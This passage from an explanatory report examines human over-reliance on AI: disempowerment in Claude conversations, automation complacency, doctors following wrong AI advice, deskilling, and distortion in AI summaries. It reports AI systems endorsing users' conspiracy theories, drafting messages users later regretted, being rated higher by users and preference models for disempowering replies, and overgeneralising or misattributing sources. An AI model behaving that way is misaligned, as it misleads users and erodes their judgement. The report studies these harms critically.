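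Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowerment themselves but might make it more likely:

- Authority projection, in which the user treats the chatbot's judgement as superior. Some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions.
- Attachment, a strong emotional bond with the chatbot.
- Reliance and dependency, in which the user has trouble getting through the day without it.
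- Vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, a major upheaval or isolation.

Of the severe factors, vulnerability was the most common, appearing in about one in 300 conversations. As each factor became more severe, the potential for disempowerment and the share of those conversations with signs of actual disempowerment both mostly rose. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actual disempowerment. These are all correlations, and a user in crisis may be easier to mislead or may ask Claude the kinds of questions on which anyone could be misled.

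Evidence of actual harm came from what users wrote. Some had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the rates they report are probably a lower bound, because a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice has no particular reason to go back and say so.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. This measure counts a rating as a success even when Opus calls a conversation severe and a person would call it moderate. When cases are as rare as one in 1,300, a few such errors could change the rate considerably.

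Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of those would involve severe potential for reality distortion. This figure counts conversations rather than people harmed. One person with a delusion might account for dozens of them, and many users may not have believed what the chatbot told them. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot behaves like Claude and that its users ask about similar things. A companion app, where few conversations are about software development, would probably have a higher rate. We also can't tell from the figure how many people would have held the same false belief without a chatbot, perhaps with encouragement from an online forum.

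The higher approval ratings mentioned earlier come from a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The users' ratings might partly reflect a real wish to defer, since a user who is tired of making decisions may be grateful to hand them over.

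In the feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues don't claim the models caused it. The people leaving feedback may have changed, or users may have grown more trusting.

To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. They argue that small losses of judgement can add up, because a person who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs, but they can't test this with their data. They also separate lost judgement from lost skill, which they count as disempowering only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately or to act on her own values. They would not consider someone disempowered because she can no longer write an awkward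 email without help, provided her emails still express what she means.

### Who is most at risk

Several studies suggest that people with anxious attachment, who tend to fear rejection and want a lot of closeness, may be especially vulnerable to problematic AI use. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* reports a survey that measured this trait, people's emotional bond to an AI, their tendency to see human qualities in it, and signs of problematic use such as failed attempts to cut back. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should treat anxiously attached people as a vulnerable group. They also warn that the way someone talks to ChatGPT may reveal their attachment style, even when they only want help with homework. A company could use that information to protect anxiously attached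 users or to prolong their conversations.

Anxious attachment usually develops long before a person starts using chatbots, so it is more likely to lead to heavy use than to result from it. This makes its link to heavy use somewhat more convincing than the link between loneliness and heavy use. But a recent breakup could increase both a person's fear of rejection and the time they spend with a chatbot.

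People with little human support may also be at greater risk. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes a study of Character.AI users by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Users who turned to chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing, and frequent chatting and sharing personal information were part of the same pattern. But unhappy people with few friends might also do these things for comfort, so the study can't distinguish users harmed by a companion from those who were already unhappy when they started.

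This selection problem affects nearly everything known about vulnerable users. Studies of Reddit include only people who post, and interview studies include only people who agree to talk. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon project that is using court documents to learn how harmful relationships with chatbots develop. These documents can contain detailed histories that researchers can't otherwise get, but only the most serious cases reach court. The team also plans to simulate users with different characteristics, which avoids exposing anyone to harm but requires the researchers to guess correctly how such people would behave.

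Randomised trials avoid much of this but are poorly suited to studying small groups. To find out whether a warm persona harms anxious people more than others, researchers have to compare its effects on the two groups. Even if each group makes up half the sample, detecting a difference between the two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. If one group is rare, the trial has to be far larger still. As a rough guide, if severe vulnerability were as common among people as it was in Claude conversations, about seven of the 2,028 participants in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues would have had it, spread across five versions of the model.

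## Automation complacency: how people monitor a machine that is usually right

People also hand over their judgement to machines that have no persona. In the classic experiments on this, many of them in simulated cockpits, researchers made the machine fail now and then and counted how many failures people noticed.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes this problem in industrial plants that run mostly by themselves. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators still do the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong.

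Bainbridge cites vigilance research published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down the readings to force them to look, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

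Operators also find it hard to tell whether the machine is right. A company may install an automatic system because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster. The operator then can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to assess it either. Bainbridge writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." That is too strong as a general rule, since many answers, such as a sudoku solution, are easier to check than to find. It applies best where checking an answer means doing the whole job again.

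Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a pipe leaks slowly, a controller may keep the pressure steady by pumping harder, so the reading looks normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI summary that leaves out a condition does almost the opposite, because it still reads fluently and nothing in it shows that the condition is missing.

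### Catching a machine's failures

The first direct measurements of complacency came ten years later. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

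After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The detection rates usually given for this experiment are about 33% for constant reliability and 82% for variable reliability. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so the quality of the machine does not fully explain the difference. People seem to get used to a steady routine, and changes in reliability may remind them that it can fail.

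When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Boredom alone therefore can't explain the result, since people could watch well enough for a whole session but didn't when they also had to steer a plane. The finding doesn't refute the older research on vigilance, because the simulated routine failed fairly often, while an operator in a real plant may wait months for a failure.

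Making a machine periodically less reliable is not a practical way to keep its operator alert. Bainbridge rejected a similar idea, artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

A machine that gives advice can mislead people as well as fail to warn them. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students took part in a simplified flight simulation with eight runs of just over eight minutes each. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press buttons when their plane passed certain points on a map or when a gauge went into the red.

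Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events. It failed to announce six, which allowed omission errors, and gave a wrong instruction on another six, which allowed commission errors. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they could have checked the aid with a glance at the right part of the screen.

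Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The aid still improved performance overall. The table breaks down the average number of events that students in each group handled correctly. The figure for wrong instructions in the last column is the total minus the other results.

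| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events on which it was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students handled about 11 more events correctly because of the aid when it worked, and about six fewer when it failed. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have remained a net help until its failure rate rose from 12% to about 20% of events. This calculation treats every event as equally important, but in a real cockpit, one of the six losses might matter more than all 11 gains.

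The students followed the aid when it was wrong, even though they thought it less reliable than it was. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the reliability of its instructions by a similar amount. This fits the idea that over-reliance is a behaviour and not an attitude. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The students had little at stake beyond course credit, but Skitka reports that automation bias also appeared in a related study with professional pilots.

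Wrong advice seems to do more damage than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people an aid that worked perfectly for several trials of a simulated process-control task, then gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Accuracy fell much further after the wrong diagnosis. People who received no diagnosis mostly took longer and did somewhat worse, probably because they knew they had to diagnose the fault themselves.

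### Why attention drifts away from the machine

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained both complacency and automation bias mainly by how people direct their attention. A pilot who stops steering sees the plane drift within seconds, but if she stops checking an automatic monitor, usually nothing happens. When she is busy, she naturally takes attention from the monitor first. Each time nothing goes wrong, she has a little less reason to check it the next time.

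Complacency grows with workload because every extra manual task competes for the attention needed to check the machine. When there is only one task, there is no competition. A machine that is nearly always right also creates a problem that a bad machine doesn't, because people who fail to check a bad machine quickly find out that they should have.

Advice also reduces attention because people normally look for the cause of a fault only until they have an answer. If the machine supplies one at the start, they may never look. Even those who look may not take in what they see, like the operators who copied numbers into their log without noticing them. Requiring people to open the evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that they check it.

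According to Parasuraman and Manzey, both experts and beginners are susceptible to complacency, and simple practice does not cure it. An expert should be better at recognising a mistake, but only if she looks at it. The machine fails as rarely for her as for a beginner, so she too learns that checking rarely finds a mistake. She may also have a longer record of the machine being right, and more other work to do.

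Researchers often infer a lack of attention from the errors it is supposed to explain, which weakens this account. Someone who followed a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and decided to trust the computer instead. These failures need different remedies, but researchers can't distinguish them by counting errors.

### Doctors and wrong AI advice

Medicine is a good place to test whether these results carry over to AI, because doctors are experts and researchers can often check their answers against a definite right one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from nothing suspicious to very probably cancer. The researchers chose a category for each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct,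 to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. There were few of them, however. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 images they would have misjudged without one. A system that is wrong about 30% of the time would also be unusually bad, but this probably makes the result more worrying, because the radiologists had many chances to notice its mistakes.

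Language models give advice in sentences, with reasons, and doctors can ignore it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of how physicians respond to errors from ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult the model's recommendations. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and kept all six free of errors for the rest.

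Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. This is a large effect for physicians who had recently learned that such errors occur.

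The trial doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI. The comparison group received perfect advice, so part of the difference between the groups comes from the help that correct advice gives. Suppose a physician would get 70% of the cases right alone, 85% with good advice and 65% with bad advice. The trial would show a 20-point gap on the flawed cases, although the bad advice lowered accuracy by only five points. The trial's main weakness is that it lacked a third group with no recommendations, which would have separated the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

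Another trial points to the opposite problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 plus their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Many physicians with access to the model must therefore have failed to get good answers from it, or set those answers aside. The researchers had written their prompt carefully, which a busy doctor may not do.

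Doctors sometimes follow a model when it is wrong and sometimes ignore it when it is right. The two trials are compatible because neither shows how well doctors can tell good advice from bad. If they can't, telling them to be more sceptical would lead them to follow less bad advice but also to ignore more good advice. Both trials also used written cases, which leave out the patient in the room and the others waiting. Research on workload suggests that busy doctors would check less.

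### What a human check is worth

Companies often answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will review the output. How much this helps depends on how many errors the reviewer catches.

Suppose an insurer uses software that decides claims and gets 10% of them wrong. A clerk reviews every decision, and the insurer can truthfully tell its customers so, however many errors he catches. In 1,000 claims, the software makes 100 errors. If the clerk catches 85% of them, 15 remain, and the insurer gets 1.5% of its claims wrong. If he catches 30%, 70 remain, and it gets 7% wrong. The 85% and 30% catch rates are close to those in the flight simulation under variable and constant reliability, respectively.

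An insurer might estimate the clerk's value by testing him without the software. If he decides 85% of claims correctly on his own, the insurer can multiply the software's 10% error rate by his 15% to get an expected error rate of 1.5%, provided that the clerk's mistakes are independent of the software's, meaning he is no more likely to err on a claim the software got wrong than on any other.

One reason to doubt this is that some claims are difficult for everybody. In the following example, the clerk is still right 85% of the time overall, and he decides each claim before he sees the software's answer.

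| Claims | Software's errors | Clerk's accuracy | Errors he catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy ones | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| 200 difficult ones | 80 | 45% | 36 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 85% | 55 |

The clerk leaves 45 errors, so 4.5% of decisions are wrong, three times what the simple multiplication predicts. The rate is higher because most of the software's errors are in the claims that he also finds hard. He hasn't been careless, and the software hasn't influenced him.

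In practice, a reviewer usually sees the machine's answer first, which makes his judgement still less independent. The mammography experiment shows how large this effect can be. His diligence also depends on the machine's record. If the insurer buys better software that is wrong only 4% of the time, and the clerk relaxes and catches 30% of its errors instead of 85%, then 2.8% of decisions will be wrong, up from 1.5% with the worse software and an alert clerk. To make fewer wrong decisions than before with the relaxed clerk, the insurer would need software with an error rate below about 2.1%.

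A second reviewer may help less than expected. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the same simulation, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, about 31%, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If each member of a pair had missed 31% of the events independently, both would have missed the same event less than 10% of the time.

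The test of pairs was imperfect because the co-pilot also had to do a sheet of multiplication problems, though real co-pilots and second reviewers have other work too. Each may assume that the other is watching, and psychologists have long known that people tend to make less effort in a group. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference either. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on missed events.

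### When it makes sense not to check

A person can miss a machine's failure without being complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should first work out how often an ideal monitor would check. Even an ideal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, because nobody can look at everything at once. It would be unfair to call someone complacent unless they checked less often than the ideal monitor would.

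How much a person should check a machine's work depends on how serious its errors are. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 85% of errors, and the machine is wrong 10% of the time. A check then catches an error 8.5% of the time, so checking saves time only if an average error would take more than about 24 minutes to fix. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, an average error would have to take nearly four hours to fix. A person who checks a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one may therefore be right to do so, and she can use the time she saves for work where her attention is more useful.

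Skitka's first experiment partly supports this, since students with the aid did better overall despite their errors. Their decision to follow wrong instructions is harder to defend, because checking a gauge took about a second and they knew the gauges were never wrong. But each glance took their eyes off a moving target, and nobody would die in a simulated crash, so their behaviour may have been reasonable in the experiment even if it would be dangerous in a real plane.

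One difficulty with defending complacency as a sensible use of attention is that the person who saves time by not checking is often not the person harmed by the error. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion without checking it saves time, but the patient's cancer may go untreated, and that harm may outweigh the time saved.

Second, people have to know roughly how often the machine is wrong, and ordinary use is a slow way to find out. A machine with a 5% error rate will give 30 correct answers in a row about one time in five, so some new users could easily conclude that it never errs. Users also learn only about the errors they discover. If they have stopped checking, they will mistake errors that cause no immediate trouble for correct answers, and their confidence will grow without good reason.

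### Losing the skill itself

These calculations treat each check separately, but doing a task or checking it carefully also keeps a person in practice. Complacency can end as soon as she decides to pay attention, but attention won't be enough if she has lost the skill.

Bainbridge described how plant operators can lose their skills while monitoring an automatic system. Experienced operators change the output of a process smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Operators also take over only when something is wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too, because people find it hard to recall what they seldom use.

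An operator can also lack a third thing, a sense of what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have it, even if their skills are perfect. So a slow or clumsy response to a machine's failure is not in itself evidence of lost skill. A better test for lost skill is to see how well people do the ordinary task without the machine.

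*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the AI and others without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it.

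Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% of the earlier rate, though news reports often called this a 6% drop. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

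In a comment published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London treated it as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The study deserves attention for that reason, but its design is fairly weak. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and they compared different patients before and after the change. They still found a decline after adjusting for some of the differences between the patients.

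Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the doctors also became much busier. The study covered 795 colonoscopies before the change and 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas even if they have lost no skill.

The results from the AI-assisted procedures support this doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients. That was more than they found without it in the same months, but less than the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. If lost skill were the only change, the AI would probably have made up for more of it, because it is designed to point out growths that doctors miss. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more rushed, and the AI made up part of the difference.

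Even if the AI caused the whole decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have lost the habit of actively searching the screen because they were used to a box appearing around anything suspicious. That would be closer to complacency that continues after the AI is removed, and it might wear off after a few weeks. Researchers would have to follow the same doctors for longer to find out whether their detection rate recovers.

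The greater danger may be to people who never acquire the skill. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on people who had been manual operators, and that later generations would lack their skills. A medical student who learns to diagnose with a chatbot at hand is in a similar position. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which piloted a lecture and a chatbot exercise with second-year medical students, describes the evidence on automation bias at this stage of training as limited.

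AI research has largely ignored the question. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences and found none on deskilling. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with any threat to users' thinking or mental health. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words for the same problem. Much of the relevant work also appears in medical and psychological journals, though the people who build these systems are less likely to read those than the conference papers.

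## How AI summaries and notes change what they report

A person who accepts an AI summary without checking it loses little if the summary is accurate. The risk depends on how often summaries misreport their sources and which parts they get wrong.

### Six kinds of distortion

Suppose a school newsletter contains this paragraph:

> In a six-week trial, 24 of the 40 pupils who used the reading app improved their scores. The head teacher, Ms Okafor, was encouraged, but said the school would buy the app only if next term's results were as good. Mr Lane, a parent governor, called it a waste of money.

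A summary could distort it in at least six ways.

| Kind of distortion | Line in the summary | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "The app costs £3 per pupil." | The newsletter gives no price |
| Altered content | "34 of the 40 pupils improved." | The number was 24 |
| Dropped qualification | "The school will buy the app." | The purchase depends on next term's results |
| Over-broad conclusion | "The app improves children's reading." | A result for 40 pupils over six weeks has become a claim about children in general |
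| Changed tone or emphasis | "Ms Okafor was thrilled with the trial." | She was only encouraged |
| Wrong attribution | "Ms Okafor called the app a waste of money." | Mr Lane said that |

These categories overlap. The over-broad conclusion also drops a qualification, and a summary that left out Mr Lane would change the emphasis even if every statement in it were accurate. Researchers define the categories differently, which is one reason the error rates they report are hard to compare.

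Omissions are the hardest distortions to see from the summary alone. A reader who doubts a price in a summary can search the source and find that it isn't there, but a missing condition gives her nothing to search for. She could check everything in a ten-line summary of a 40-page report with about ten searches. To find out what the summary left out, she would have to read all 40 pages.

A summary also has to leave things out, so an omission is an error only if the missing part matters to the reader. The condition on buying the app is unimportant to a parent who wants to know how the trial went, but very important to the person who pays the school's bills. The software often has no information about which of them is reading.

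### Scientific papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that AI summaries of research often draw over-broad conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts (scientists' own summaries of their papers) and 600 of full medical articles.

The researchers classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared how often such conclusions appeared in the summaries and in the originals.

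For example, one abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". This summary leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and a doctor who read it might think the trial had shown that the drug was safe.

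The table gives the results for 100 abstracts from medical journals, of which 20% already contained a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Generalised conclusions after a plain request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
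| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across all the summaries of abstracts, telling these models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The instruction made most of the models worse, with the exception of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

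Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to how trying not to think of a pink elephant makes people think of one. A simpler explanation is that a general claim doesn't look inaccurate, so the instruction gave the models no reason to keep details such as the 26 weeks. However, that would only explain why the instruction didn't help, not why it made the summaries worse.

The paper's abstract slightly understates this result. It reports that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases even when asked for accuracy, but the 26% is DeepSeek's score after the plain request. With the accuracy request, the range was 60% to 73%. These figures subtract the 20% of originals that already had a generalised conclusion. LLaMA 3.3's odds of a generalised conclusion were 39 times those of the original abstracts, but this sounds more dramatic than it is because odds climb steeply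 as a percentage approaches 100. The share of generalised conclusions rose from 20% to about 90%.

For 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of such conclusions were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones (4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is a demanding comparison, since experts wrote the human summaries for other experts. Press releases from a university that wants newspaper coverage might be no better than the models' summaries.

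Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. LLaMA's rate rose from 51% to 89% between versions, and ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. Claude's rate also rose, though none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the human raters used in training may prefer confident, widely applicable answers, which would fit the way training on human approval affects sycophancy.

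The comparison between older and newer models is imperfect because the researchers reached most of the newer ones through public websites, where they couldn't control the temperature, a setting for how random the choice of each word is. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. Developers have also released newer models since the last of these tests in March 2025. The table is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot would score today, but it does show that newer models don't automatically summarise more faithfully.

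The study measures wording, not harm. One of its examples of an overgeneralisation is a summary saying that coffee "does not significantly increase" a kind of extra heartbeat, where the abstract said it did not do so in the trial. Few readers would be harmed by that difference. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true or well supported. They argue that a summary should report the claims in the original text, which is fair, but a summary can fail this test and still leave a reader with a correct belief.

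### News

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, looked for a wider range of errors. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing and context. They also judged whether each answer separated opinion from fact and whether it added opinions that the source didn't contain.

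They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Significant sourcing problems, including missing sources and links that did not support the claim, were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20%, and 14% lacked context that a non-expert would need.

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been much lower, at about 34%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the gap came from sourcing, where Gemini had significant problems in 72% of its answers and no other assistant had them in more than 24%.

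Gemini distorted its source in several ways when Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as evidence, credited the joke to Radio France without saying it was satire, and slightly changed the wording of a quotation. The link beside it led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this material. A reader who saw only the answer would have thought that a respected broadcaster had made the claim seriously.

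The type of question also made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU and BBC conclude that assistants struggle most with fast-moving stories, detailed information, and topics that require separating fact from opinion. Busy people are also most likely to want summaries of these stories.

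The 45% reflects how well the assistants found sources as well as how well they condensed them, so it is not an error rate for summaries alone. Someone who pastes in a single article avoids the risk that the assistant will choose poor sources. Each question also began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. This is a sensible way to test attribution, but most people don't ask for news that way, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The journalists were judging how a competing product treated their own employers' work, and they did not rate their own bulletins by the same criteria. A strict reviewer would probably find missing context in some of those bulletins too.

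An earlier BBC study allows a limited comparison over time. Among answers that BBC journalists assessed, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures when it reported a new warning from the EBU.

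The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested more recent chatbots for its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were generally right and resisted well-established false claims, but their answers often were incomplete, lacked context or were poorly sourced. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar pattern of correct facts with poor context and judgement.

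One of Gemini's mistakes in the Full Fact test shows how an altered figure can give readers no reason to suspect it. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 who arrived in July, giving 12,210. Both source figures were real and the subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August.

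Chatbots did worse in a test by the start-up Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain hidden errors. It graded the answers with its own AI model, which may have made mistakes.

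These tests all measure answers to questions. The chatbot run by ChatEurope, a joint project of European news organisations, is a closer parallel to summarising because it answers only from an editor-selected collection of their articles. ChatEurope (2026) says that the team first chose the fastest model available, but its answers left out details from the articles. A slower, more capable model did markedly better. The team gives no error rates and is describing its own product, but its experience suggests that companies that choose a model for speed may get answers that leave out more details.

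### Product reviews

A summary can also change how favourable a text sounds. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested this with 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. A model summarised each text, and GPT-4o-mini labelled both the original and the summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

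UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, rounds this figure to 26.5% and applies it to reviews, but the figure is an average across reviews and interviews. The rates for the six models average about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews.

The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and five open-weight models, four of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Alessa and colleagues added Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B after peer reviewers asked for newer models. These two changed the sentiment of reviews in 27.8% and 26.5% of cases, compared with about 15% for GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models. Here again the newer models were not better, though both are far smaller than a leading commercial system.

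Most of the changes were mild. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), lists them by type for the first four models. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of reviews sound more favourable and 8.1% less favourable, so it had no overall tendency to make reviews more favourable. It turned negative reviews positive in only 1.4% of cases, and the highest rate among the four models was 2.2%.

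The labels are also rather crude. A peer reviewer objected that the method gives each text a single label, even though many texts mix praise and criticism. If a review praises a radio's sound and complains about its battery, GPT-4o-mini might label the review neutral and a fair summary positive. Some of the measured changes may therefore result more from the labelling than from the summaries.

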